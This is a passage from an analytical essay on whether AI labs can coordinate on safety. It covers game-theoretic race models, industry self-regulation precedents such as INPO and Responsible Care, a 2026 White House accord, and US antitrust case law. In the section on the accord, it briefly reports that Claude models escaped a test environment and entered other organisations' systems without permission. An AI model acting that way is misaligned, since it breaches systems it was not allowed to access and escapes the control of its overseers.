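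Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a burst of progress for months. This delay can make pacing harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead in proportion to the delay, and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. It can survive any delay when the risk is high, but no amount of transparency will produce it when the risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps by having an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the lab.

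*Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm fears that its rival may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop together or race forever. If trust is high, a rational firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks as trust grows.

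Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will notice sooner and follow. But it also makes it less risky to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if the race continued, and each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. The firms can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about 0.6 units.

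This result counts against the view of Askell and colleagues that openness is unlikely to do much harm. It may not apply to real labs, though, because a lab that pauses training can resume it the next morning, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that reversible stops would change their analysis. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows firms to resume and finds that shorter delays make pacing easier to sustain. It seems more plausible that openness generally helps labs that can respond quickly to a breach, but that seeing a distrusted rival slightly more clearly may only give everyone a reason to wait.

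### More than two labs

Askell and colleagues leave the effect of the number of developers as an open question, but their inequality can give a rough estimate. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and a single reckless one would spoil the benefit of being careful. If the lab judges each rival separately and trusts them equally, the chance that all four cooperate is its trust in one rival raised to the fourth power. Where 50% trust in a single rival was enough, the lab now needs 84% in each of the four, and where 1/3 was enough, it needs 76%. These thresholds are probably too high, because labs influence one another and a slow rival's recklessness may not matter much. Still, they suggest that promises between two leading labs will be of limited use if a third is close behind.

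In the version of the race that Han and colleagues built for many teams, more rivals also increase both a careful team's loss and an unsafe team's gain, at least before counting the cost of precautions and the final prize. In each round, teams divide the market in proportion to their speed. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, a lone careful team earns 20% less against one unsafe rival, and 29% less against four, than it would if every team were careful. A lone unsafe team earns 20% more than it would by being careful when it has one careful rival, and 36% more when it has four. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game played by Fernández Domingos and Han's participants to more companies in a similar way.

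Han and colleagues also include the chance that customers discover a team is unsafe and stop using its product for that round. With the same figures, a lone cheat's extra income from the round disappears when the chance of discovery reaches about 17% with two teams, or about 27% with five. This gives a rough idea of how much checking a larger group would need, although a big final prize would still tempt teams to cheat.

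In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model when people will follow voluntary ethical guidelines for AI. Each member of a group can give something up to comply. If too few comply, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Members copy those who do well. Cooperation is more likely when members give up little to comply, the perceived danger is high and the group is small.

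Group size matters because one member's compliance changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one short of the number it needs. Suppose at least half the group must comply, members would lose half of what they have, on average, if the group failed, and each other member has a 50% chance of complying. Complying is then worth up to 19% of a member's resources in a group of five, but only 9% in a group of twenty. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend modest, separate agreements that small groups join voluntarily, and warn against combining many demands in one document. Their model describes how norms spread among researchers who imitate one another and aren't racing for a prize, so it is only loose evidence about labs.

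Restraint is still possible when there are many labs. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their most favourable result extends to any number of firms. In that result, rational firms see immediately when another firm stops, and the race ends by a definite point. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it, and this continues down to the last firm, which has no reason to continue alone. But the result requires perfect visibility and complete confidence in everyone's rationality, which are harder to achieve with more firms.

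In these models, agreements are easier to sustain among a few labs that can watch one another closely and respond quickly to a breach. The same conditions would help a group of sellers keep their prices up. The inequality is the same whether the labs are cooperating on safety or on price, so a competition authority would have to look beyond the structure of an agreement to tell the two apart.

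## Why labs were expected to manage without governments

Before 2023, researchers gave two kinds of reason for relying on the labs. Governments seemed to know too little about AI, and to move too slowly, to regulate it well. The labs also stood to gain from a safer industry. Askell and colleagues made both arguments, and held that labs could start cooperating without waiting for governments and had some reason to want to. Hua and Belfield added two reasons to think labs would cooperate. Neither group argued that governments were unnecessary. Askell and colleagues count regulation among the forces that stop companies from cutting corners, and they end by asking what role governments should play.

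### Doubts about regulators

In 2019 there was little AI-specific regulation from governments or industry. Askell and colleagues worried about bad rules, citing research suggesting that poorly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. Good rules would require a detailed understanding of the technology, and a regulator that couldn't measure a system's risk might be much too strict or much too lax.

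This objection also applies to self-regulation, since developers may struggle to measure safety too. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident company may spend too little on precautions. A lab has better access to its own models than an official does, but it also has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably, especially when a rival is about to launch.

They also pointed out that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a country that regulated them might lose them to one with looser rules. They partly qualified this in a footnote, citing work in which competition between regulators sometimes led to more regulation. The relocation argument was probably the weakest of the reasons, because a government can still regulate what a lab sells to customers in its country after the lab moves away. Hua and Belfield describe how EU competition law can reach any foreign company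 with customers in the EU and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Legislators can give a safety law a similar reach, as the EU later did with its AI Act.

The argument about speed has held up better. Askell and colleagues noted that AI systems can act much faster than people, as in flash crashes, when trading algorithms move prices before anyone can intervene. They also considered the possibility that AI would advance suddenly, leaving one company years ahead of the rest. Lawsuits and lost customers would then come too late to make that company careful. They thought precautions taken in advance, such as industry self-regulation and international oversight, might work better in that case. International oversight would need governments, so the argument supports acting early but doesn't settle who should act.

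### What the labs stood to gain

If every lab would be better off in a careful industry than in a reckless one, each has a reason to help make the industry careful. Askell and colleagues call the extra value the cooperation surplus and argue that companies should be willing to put resources into anything that makes them more likely to get it. In the first set of numbers above, being careful together was worth 4 to each lab and rushing together was worth 1, so the surplus was 3. A joint inspection body that raised the chance of the careful outcome from zero to 50% would be worth 1.5 to each lab.

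But each lab would rather have the others pay for the inspectors, so setting up the body is also a collective action problem, which the surplus alone doesn't solve. Askell and colleagues also mention a less noble motive: industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation. That motive depends on a believable threat that the government will act.

Hua and Belfield thought cooperation was feasible despite fierce rivalry, first because governments, campaigners and the public were all demanding responsible AI. Companies had therefore come to compete on responsible conduct. A company that fell short could suffer badly, as Facebook did after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested its users' data. Hua and Belfield also cited the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act as evidence of this pressure, so they expected companies to behave well partly because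 regulators were preparing to require it.

This reason also complicates the legal position, because if labs compete to be the most responsible, an agreement on how responsible to be may weaken that competition. A lab that would have tested for six months to impress its customers might test for only the three months the labs agreed on.

Their second reason was that one company's gain from cooperation need not be another's loss. Labs that tell each other about accidents can all avoid repeating them, and shared safety tests can lead customers to trust the whole industry's products more. Hua and Belfield saw such cooperation already happening in bodies like the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with charities and academics.

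These benefits are real, but they come mostly from the cheaper kinds of cooperation. Hua and Belfield admit that some of the longer-term proposals would require a company to give up a large share of its profits or effectively shut down. They justify those sacrifices by the extreme risks of advanced AI, and add that leading companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to developing it safely. The case for these proposals therefore depends on the companies' sincerity, because it's hard to see how such sacrifices would benefit them financially.

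The small number of leading labs and the personal ties among their staff are mostly later explanations for why labs were expected to cooperate without governments. Such ties may make it easier to trust another lab's promises, and several founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. But neither explanation is among the two main reasons that Hua and Belfield give, and Askell and colleagues treat the number of developers as a question for future research. Shared concern about advanced AI is more likely to have been one of the original reasons, since both papers mention companies' public commitments to safety, though it can also divide people, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor.

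### Three early signs

Askell and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by the Asilomar principle on avoiding races. They argued that such statements help companies form stable expectations of one another, but conceded that the statements were still abstract.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, because it worried about misuse. It released the model in stages, starting with a small version, and gave a few research partners access for study. The full version came out that November. Askell and colleagues call this an experiment in responsible publication and mention that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took a similar approach to the Grover models. Askell and colleagues hoped such experiments would make it less risky for organisations to study a sensitive model together.

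OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 showed that a lab would hold back a model voluntarily, and that others might do something similar. But this was an easy case, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and so lost no customers by waiting, and the Allen Institute and the university were not commercial rivals. The race models concern a company that expects to lose a great deal by waiting, and in 2019 no company was in that position with a language model.

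In June 2022, three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, jointly published preliminary best practices for deploying them. The companies recommended that providers prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people their systems affect. This was closer to the cooperation researchers had hoped for, because the three were competitors and no law required them to do it. But the recommendations carried no penalties and dealt with how to offer a model responsibly. They included no commitment to wait for competitors, which was the hard part of the original problem. ChatGPT came out five months later and made the commercial stakes much higher.

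### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Other industries had tried to manage their own safety for much longer. Askell and colleagues discuss two American examples, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They report that INPO generally has the better reputation.

The chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 because the public had a poor opinion of chemical companies, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found a similar pattern, with codes in industries that citizens and officials distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, one company's accident damages them all, so they share an interest in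 preventing it.

Lenox describes three ways such a programme can fail. Under adverse selection, companies with the worst records are the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from the programme's good name. Under moral hazard, companies take less care once that good name protects them. Companies can also free-ride by staying outside and benefiting from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it. An earlier Australian study, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems within Responsible Care, which was itself meant to deal with the industry's shared problem.

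*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether membership made a difference by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Supporters of self-regulation expected companies to adopt the programme's norms because their peers had, while critics expected companies to take advantage of any scheme that didn't punish them. King and Lenox found that members had improved more slowly, and concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

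Chemical companies as a whole were getting cleaner over this period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, which third parties would verify.

A comparison like this can mislead if the companies that join differ from those that don't. Members might have improved more slowly because they had harder problems to begin with. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, whose 2013 study Askell and colleagues also cite, tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. They estimated that, among roughly 3,300 plants between 1988 and 2001, those owned by members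 produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Their data end before the programme introduced outside certification in 2002, so the result applies only to the earlier version, which also had no penalties for poor performance.

Operators of American nuclear plants founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice. Askell and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may have worked better because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, has an agreement with INPO and can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. They cite King and Lenox for the view that self-regulation may need such sanctions to succeed.

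If this explanation is right, the best-known success of industry self-regulation depended on a government. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors still had to answer to an agency with power over its licence. No agency had similar power over AI labs in 2019, or when the three companies published their practices in 2022. So, at least where no regulator exists yet, the footnote weakens the main text's suggestion that industry-led schemes could do much of the regulating.

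Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, instead calls INPO an unsupervised self-regulator. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions. Thomas has in mind supervision in which a government agency approves the self-regulator's rules, which is a stricter test than having a regulator in the background. He also says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closely monitors the industry. By his account, regulation wasn't enough by itself either, since the operators created INPO only after direct regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

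Comparing two industries can't establish how much the regulator mattered, especially since these two differ in other ways. In 1979 most nuclear operators were utilities with protected local markets. They could help each other run reactors safely without losing customers, and nobody was racing to build the first nuclear plant. An AI lab that shares a safety method or waits for a slower rival may lose a lot. The regulator may therefore deserve less credit for INPO than the footnote suggests, but that makes the comparison even less encouraging for labs, which have neither such a regulator nor protected markets.

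### The record since 2023

The largest joint commitment by AI companies came at a government's request. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. That July, seven companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Fifteen companies had made the commitments by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

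The companies faced no penalties for breaking the commitments. The Biden administration treated them as a step toward firmer rules and built on them in its October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which left the companies' own policies as the main restraint on most of them in the United States.

Those policies then became less demanding in some respects. As described earlier, OpenAI cut its testing time and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky system, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training in certain circumstances. Thomas argues that the structure of competition forced Anthropic to abandon a commitment it wanted to keep. This probably goes too far, since competition was only one of the reasons the company gave. But the episode does show that a company can withdraw a promise it made only to itself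 when that promise becomes hard to keep, which is when it would have mattered most.

Thomas accepts much of what Askell and colleagues said about regulators, including that the companies hold the knowledge and that law changes too slowly. He concludes that Congress should require labs to join a self-regulatory body whose rules a government agency approves. His model is FINRA, which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA can make minor rule changes at once, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) keeps the power to reverse them. Because membership is compulsory, a careful firm doesn't lose business to one that has refused to join. In Thomas's version, a lab that released a model without the required tests could face fines or have the model suspended.

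Thomas acknowledges that the financial model has had scandals. The "odd-eighths" affair of 1994 is a useful warning for a similar arrangement in AI. Dealers on Nasdaq, then a self-regulated market under SEC supervision, had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high at investors' expense. Thomas says the SEC responded by requiring a wider range of people on the governing board, and he recommends strong independent representation for an AI body, which might have only a dozen members.

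Others expect self-regulation to matter more because government has become weaker. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that Congress is slow and divided, that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and that AI policy changes with each president. It therefore expects self-regulation to become a primary form of AI governance in the United States in the near term. Writers from 2019 to 2021 worried about whether officials would understand AI, while the concern here is whether even officials who understood it could make a rule that survived in court. The article also identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on self-regulation, and labs have since asked for an antitrust exemption.

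### The White House Accord

The Trump administration openly chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new term for AI. The White House later listed xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

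The accord followed a run of accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord asks companies to set up four layers of control. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

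Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The original text gave no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table matches these dates to the accord's four layers.

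| Layer | Purpose | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
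| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The minimum standards are internal, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without showing that they were as strict as a rival's.

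Even so, the accord provides for outside checks from the start, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade. It still falls some way short of INPO, because the companies choose their own auditors and the accord gives no agency the power to stop a company that fails an audit. The government can threaten to legislate, and in October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). How much labs fear such a warning will depend on whether they expect this administration or the next Congress to act on it.

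The four layers also do little about the race between labs. They should make it harder for a lab to overlook a dangerous model, which matters if accidents come from carelessness. But the accord doesn't set a minimum testing period or ask labs to slow down together. A lab whose auditor finds a serious problem could still expect to lose customers while fixing it.

The signatories, who are competitors, agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, helps lead the task force. His involvement probably makes the commission less likely to object to the meetings, but customers can still sue. Four had already sued over the labs' talk of slowing down before the accord existed.

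## US law: when rivals may agree on safety

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The section also covers only agreements, so a lab that delays a model entirely on its own doesn't violate it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out that courts don't infer an agreement merely because rivals watch and adapt to one another.

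The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who may recover three times their losses.

### How a court chooses a test

Courts examine agreements between competitors in one of three ways, and the choice often settles the case.

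| Test | When a court uses it | What the defendants can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Per se illegality | The agreement is of a type that almost always harms competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or restricting output | That they made no agreement, or that it was of a different type |
| Quick look | Anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that the agreement would hurt customers | That it has some benefit to competition, which they have to show from the start |
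| Rule of reason | The harm isn't obvious | That the other side hasn't proved any harm, or that the benefits to competition outweigh it |

The two executives who agree by phone to wait until the end of the quarter could at least present a justification if a court applied the rule of reason. If the court instead treated their deal as a per se illegal restriction on output, it would not consider evidence that the extra tests had uncovered a serious fault.

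Under the rule of reason, a judge considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether it is a good idea overall. Preventing an accident counts in the agreement's favor only if it also makes the market work better, for instance because customers get a product as safe as they expected.

Courts don't always apply the per se rule, even to restrictions on price or output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court explained that courts may decline to apply it if they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist unless competitors cooperated. College football met the second condition because teams have to agree on the rules of the game. AI labs can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to argue that courts have little experience with their type of arrangement.

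### The engineers who feared competition

Most of the relevant cases concern lawyers, engineers and dentists, whose professional bodies have long set rules for their members, citing the public interest. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a county bar association had published a list of minimum fees for legal work, and the State Bar enforced it. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal price-fixing and rejected the argument that antitrust law didn't apply to a learned profession. But it added in a footnote that, because professions have a public-service role, courts might need to treat some of their practices differently from the same practices in an ordinary business. A code of ethics for AI engineers would therefore not be exempt from antitrust law, but courts might count its professional setting in its favour.

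Three years later the Court considered whether safety could justify a professional rule against competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had adopted a rule in 1964 that forbade its members to compete on price. A client could discuss fees with an engineer only after choosing that engineer. The government sued in 1972, as NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) recounts. The society conceded that the rule restricted competition but argued that it protected the public, because price competition would tempt engineers to submit deceptively low bids and then do inferior work that might hurt people.

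This is almost the same as the argument about a race to the bottom on safety. In both arguments, competition rewards whoever spends least on care, and the public suffers the accidents. O'Keefe notes the close parallel in a footnote to his account of the case and cites the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition among engineers would endanger the public, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that courts had no authority to ask whether this was true of engineering. An exception for potentially dangerous goods and services, it wrote, would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

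The trial judge had rejected the safety defence without making any findings on whether price competition led to dangerous work. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have made those findings first, and concluded that he didn't need to. This may be the most discouraging part of the ruling for labs, because a court that followed the 1978 decision would have no reason to weigh even excellent evidence that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, such as the labs' own records of shortened tests.

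There is a good case for this strict approach. Almost any seller can claim that competition forces it to lower its quality, and a judge who had to assess each claim would end up deciding which industries should compete. Letting sellers agree on safety would also let them decide how much safety the public should pay for. The case against the strict approach is that customers who can punish a seller for harming them can't be relied on to punish it for harming other people.

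Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks AI might deserve different treatment because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the justices in the 1978 case expressly considered how engineering projects affect public safety. The danger from AI may be far greater, and that might move a judge. However, the Court's reasoning was about who may decide that competition is too dangerous, and it doesn't depend on how large the danger is.

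The Court left some room for narrower rules. It objected that the ban applied regardless of how complicated the project was or how sophisticated the client. It said the society could ask the trial court to permit a guideline aimed more closely at deceptively low bids. It also accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition among professionals.

A rule against a particular kind of bad work therefore has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge than a rule against competing. If labs agree not to release any models before the end of the quarter, they remove competition to reduce the temptation to rush, as the engineers did. If they agree not to release a model that fails a certain safety test, they can still race one another to pass it. The second agreement may also cause legal trouble, but it doesn't assume that competition itself is the problem.

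Lawyers disagree about which test the Court applied. NSPE's article describes the ruling as per se condemnation. But in 1986 the Court cited the same case as an example of its reluctance to condemn professional rules per se, and in 1999 it cited the case again to explain when a quick look is enough. The justices seem more likely to have applied the rule of reason and found that it did not allow a safety defence of this kind. That is worse for labs, because escaping the per se rule would not be enough to make a court consider their main argument.

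### Dentists and standard-setters

In the 1970s, dental insurers tried to save money by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists to send in X-rays to check what was needed. The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85% of the state's dentists belonged, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send X-rays. When the association became less enthusiastic for fear of antitrust liability, fewer than 100 dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists to continue the refusal. They called it a union, believing that the label would protect them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found the policy illegal in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986).

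The Court declined to apply the per se rule to the dentists' policy of withholding X-rays from insurers. Although the policy resembled a boycott, the Court generally reserved that rule for powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost under the rule of reason, because they had agreed to withhold something their customers wanted and could name no benefit to competition in return. The FTC didn't have to prove that anyone had paid more for treatment or study the market in detail, because it had shown that insurers around two Indiana towns couldn't get the X-rays.

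The dentists also argued that X-rays alone were a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court recognised this as another form of the engineers' argument, since the dentists were assuming that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices. The Court quoted a speech in which one of the federation's founders told colleagues that "the name of the game is money." It also noted that the dentists had produced no evidence that any patient had been harmed.

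If the leading labs all refused to sell a model that customers wanted, their position would be similar to the dentists'. They would be deciding on their customers' behalf, and a plaintiff's lawyers would search their messages for any remark about protecting profits. The labs would have better evidence of danger than the dentists had, but that would answer only the factual half of the Court's objection. Encouragement from officials would not by itself protect the labs either. When the dentists claimed that Indiana's own policy supported them, the Court replied that private collusion in line with a state's policy is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

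*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) is more encouraging, although the defendant lost. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The Court held that the defendant, one of these makers, was not immune from antitrust liability.

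In a passage that O'Keefe quotes, the justices observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But they thought private safety standards could greatly benefit competition if they were based on objective expert judgement and the procedure for setting them prevented bias from members with an economic interest in stifling competition. Most lower courts had therefore judged such standards under the rule of reason.

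The passage wasn't necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind later courts. It is still probably the most useful one for labs, because it concerns product safety and isn't limited to the professions. Its conditions would be hard to meet in AI, though, because experts disagree about what makes a model safe, and many who know the most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

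The California Dental Association had about 19,000 members, including roughly three-quarters of the dentists practising in the state. Its code prohibited false or misleading advertising. The FTC found that, in practice, the code also stopped dentists from describing their fees as low or reasonable, advertising across-the-board discounts and making any claim about quality. A federal appeals court condemned the restrictions after a "quick look" analysis. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the appeals court should have examined the restrictions' effects on competition more closely.

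The majority emphasised how little patients know compared with dentists. A patient who loses a filling can't easily tell whether the dentist did a poor job or the patient bit on a tough walnut. Limits on advertising might therefore help patients choose well by keeping out claims that nobody can check. The majority found this idea plausible enough that the appeals court should have examined it properly, but it didn't find that the restrictions actually had this effect.

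Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the FTC had already proved its case. The association had objected to advertisements for gentle care and for a one-year guarantee on dental work, and had hardly tried to separate true claims from false ones. He wrote that banning all advertising would always stop untruthful advertising, but that this was not a defence. The appeals court reconsidered the case in 2000 and ruled for the dentists, which shows that defendants who obtain rule-of-reason review can also win under it.

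The majority's reasoning applies quite well to AI, since a company that buys access to a model can seldom judge how carefully the lab tested it. But the dentists had restricted only what they said about their services. The Court explained that the relevant output was dental treatment, which limits on advertising did not obviously reduce. An agreement to keep a model off the market would affect output much more directly.

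### A code of ethics for AI engineers

O'Keefe uses a textbook by the antitrust scholars Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin to draw a rule from these cases. Unlike ordinary businesses, professionals may restrain themselves to correct a market failure, and a court will apply the rule of reason if they don't directly restrict prices or the level of output. He therefore proposes that a new or existing professional body for AI engineers adopt an ethical rule forbidding its members to build unsafe AI.

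The agreement would be among the engineers, not their employers. Presumably, an engineer whose manager told her to finish a system she considered unsafe could refuse and cite the code, and the lab would struggle to replace her if most qualified people belonged to the same body.

Engineers already have rules of this kind. The NSPE's code requires them to put public safety first. Its Board of Ethical Review applied that duty in 2008 when it decided that an engineer could not delete emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, even on a supervisor's orders. In 2015 it decided that a computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators.

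O'Keefe knows of no antitrust challenge to a canon of engineering ethics apart from the 1978 case, and infers that a safety rule for AI engineers would have some protection. The lack of challenges is weak evidence, because hardly anyone loses enough money over exit lights to file a federal lawsuit, whereas a rule that stopped a major AI model could cost its developer and its customers billions of dollars.

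#### Is it a professional body?

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court described engineering as a learned profession. O'Keefe argues that this description should cover computer engineers, though the case didn't specifically involve them. The Court noted that about 325,000 of the country's 750,000 graduate engineers had registered with a state, usually after a degree and at least four years of practice. People who train AI models generally don't need a state licence, and many would call themselves researchers. A court might accept a new society of AI engineers as a profession, but it would have less tradition to rely on than with medicine or law.

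It would also ask whose interests the body served. He suggests that the engineers arguably have no financial stake in the rule, which would count in their favour. That seems optimistic, because many engineers at the leading labs own shares in their employers and would profit if the code kept a newer competitor out. A financial interest wouldn't by itself make the code illegal, since the dentists in California had one too. But if the labs wrote the code and their employees merely voted for it, the professional label would probably protect them no better than calling themselves a "union" protected the dentists in Indiana.

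#### Does it restrict price or output?

O'Keefe says that the rule has no direct effect on price or output because it only forbids engineers from making a defective product. But banning a product reduces its output to zero, and O'Keefe himself writes, in summarizing the law, that agreements among rivals not to produce certain products are usually illegal per se.

He replies in a footnote that "level of output" means a level above zero. Restrictions on output are an antitrust concern because sellers can use them to raise prices. If oil companies each pump 10% less, they sell the remaining 90% at a higher price. If no company makes a product, there are no buyers to overcharge.

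This works well for a product that has no substitute, but a new AI model usually competes with older ones. Suppose every lab charges $20 a month for its current model, and a new model would force them all to cut their price to $15. If engineers throughout the industry refuse to finish the new model, customers keep paying $20, even though nobody has agreed on a price or on how many subscriptions to sell. The labs gain in much the same way as the oil companies.

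O'Keefe has a better answer in *Allied Tube* than in the footnote. The Court recognised that every product standard keeps some products off the market, but it still expected lower courts to judge safety standards under the rule of reason. The code's chances would then depend on how clearly it defined what it banned. O'Keefe deliberately leaves "unsafe AI" undefined because people disagree so much about its meaning. A rule against models that fail a published test would look like a standard. If members instead decided case by case which models were too dangerous, a court could more easily see the code as an agreement about what to sell.

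#### Does it correct a market failure?

The market failure he relies on is that engineers know much more than their clients about whether an AI system is safe. A rule that kept unsafe systems off the market would let customers buy without judging safety themselves, much as the advertising rules in California were supposed to help patients.

He says that the danger to the rest of the public doesn't count here. He reads *California Dental* as requiring that the benefits reach customers. He also warns that competitors can't excuse an anticompetitive agreement simply by pointing to a market failure, citing a 1941 case in which the Court found it illegal for dress manufacturers to boycott shops that sold copies of their designs.

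This is the most damaging limit on the proposal, because danger to people other than buyers is the main reason to want such a code. If a model worked perfectly for its buyers but could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the code's lawyers would have to defend a ban on it by pointing to whatever protection the ban gave buyers. That defence might be weakest for the most dangerous systems.

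The claim about knowledge has weak points too. Some customers are large companies with their own testing teams, and a court might compare them to the Indiana insurers, who employed dentists to review claims. Developers also don't always know how dangerous their own systems are. If neither side knows the danger, the engineers can't easily argue that the rule corrects an imbalance in knowledge, although they may still be better informed than most buyers.

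#### What the proposal would achieve

O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for using the rule of reason. The engineers would then have to show that their rule did more good than harm to competition, and he doesn't predict that they would. Appendix V of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report by Brundage and others, warns that collaboration between competing labs can raise antitrust issues even when its purpose is beneficial, such as making claims about AI systems easier to verify. It describes the effect on consumer welfare as the test US courts apply.

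The closest precedent he offers is *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a 1983 federal appeals court decision. The association's ethics code told doctors to use methods with a scientific basis and not to associate professionally with anyone who didn't. The association applied the code to chiropractors, and several of them sued. It said it was protecting patients. The court thought the case raised questions of enough "delicacy and novelty" to avoid the per se rule.

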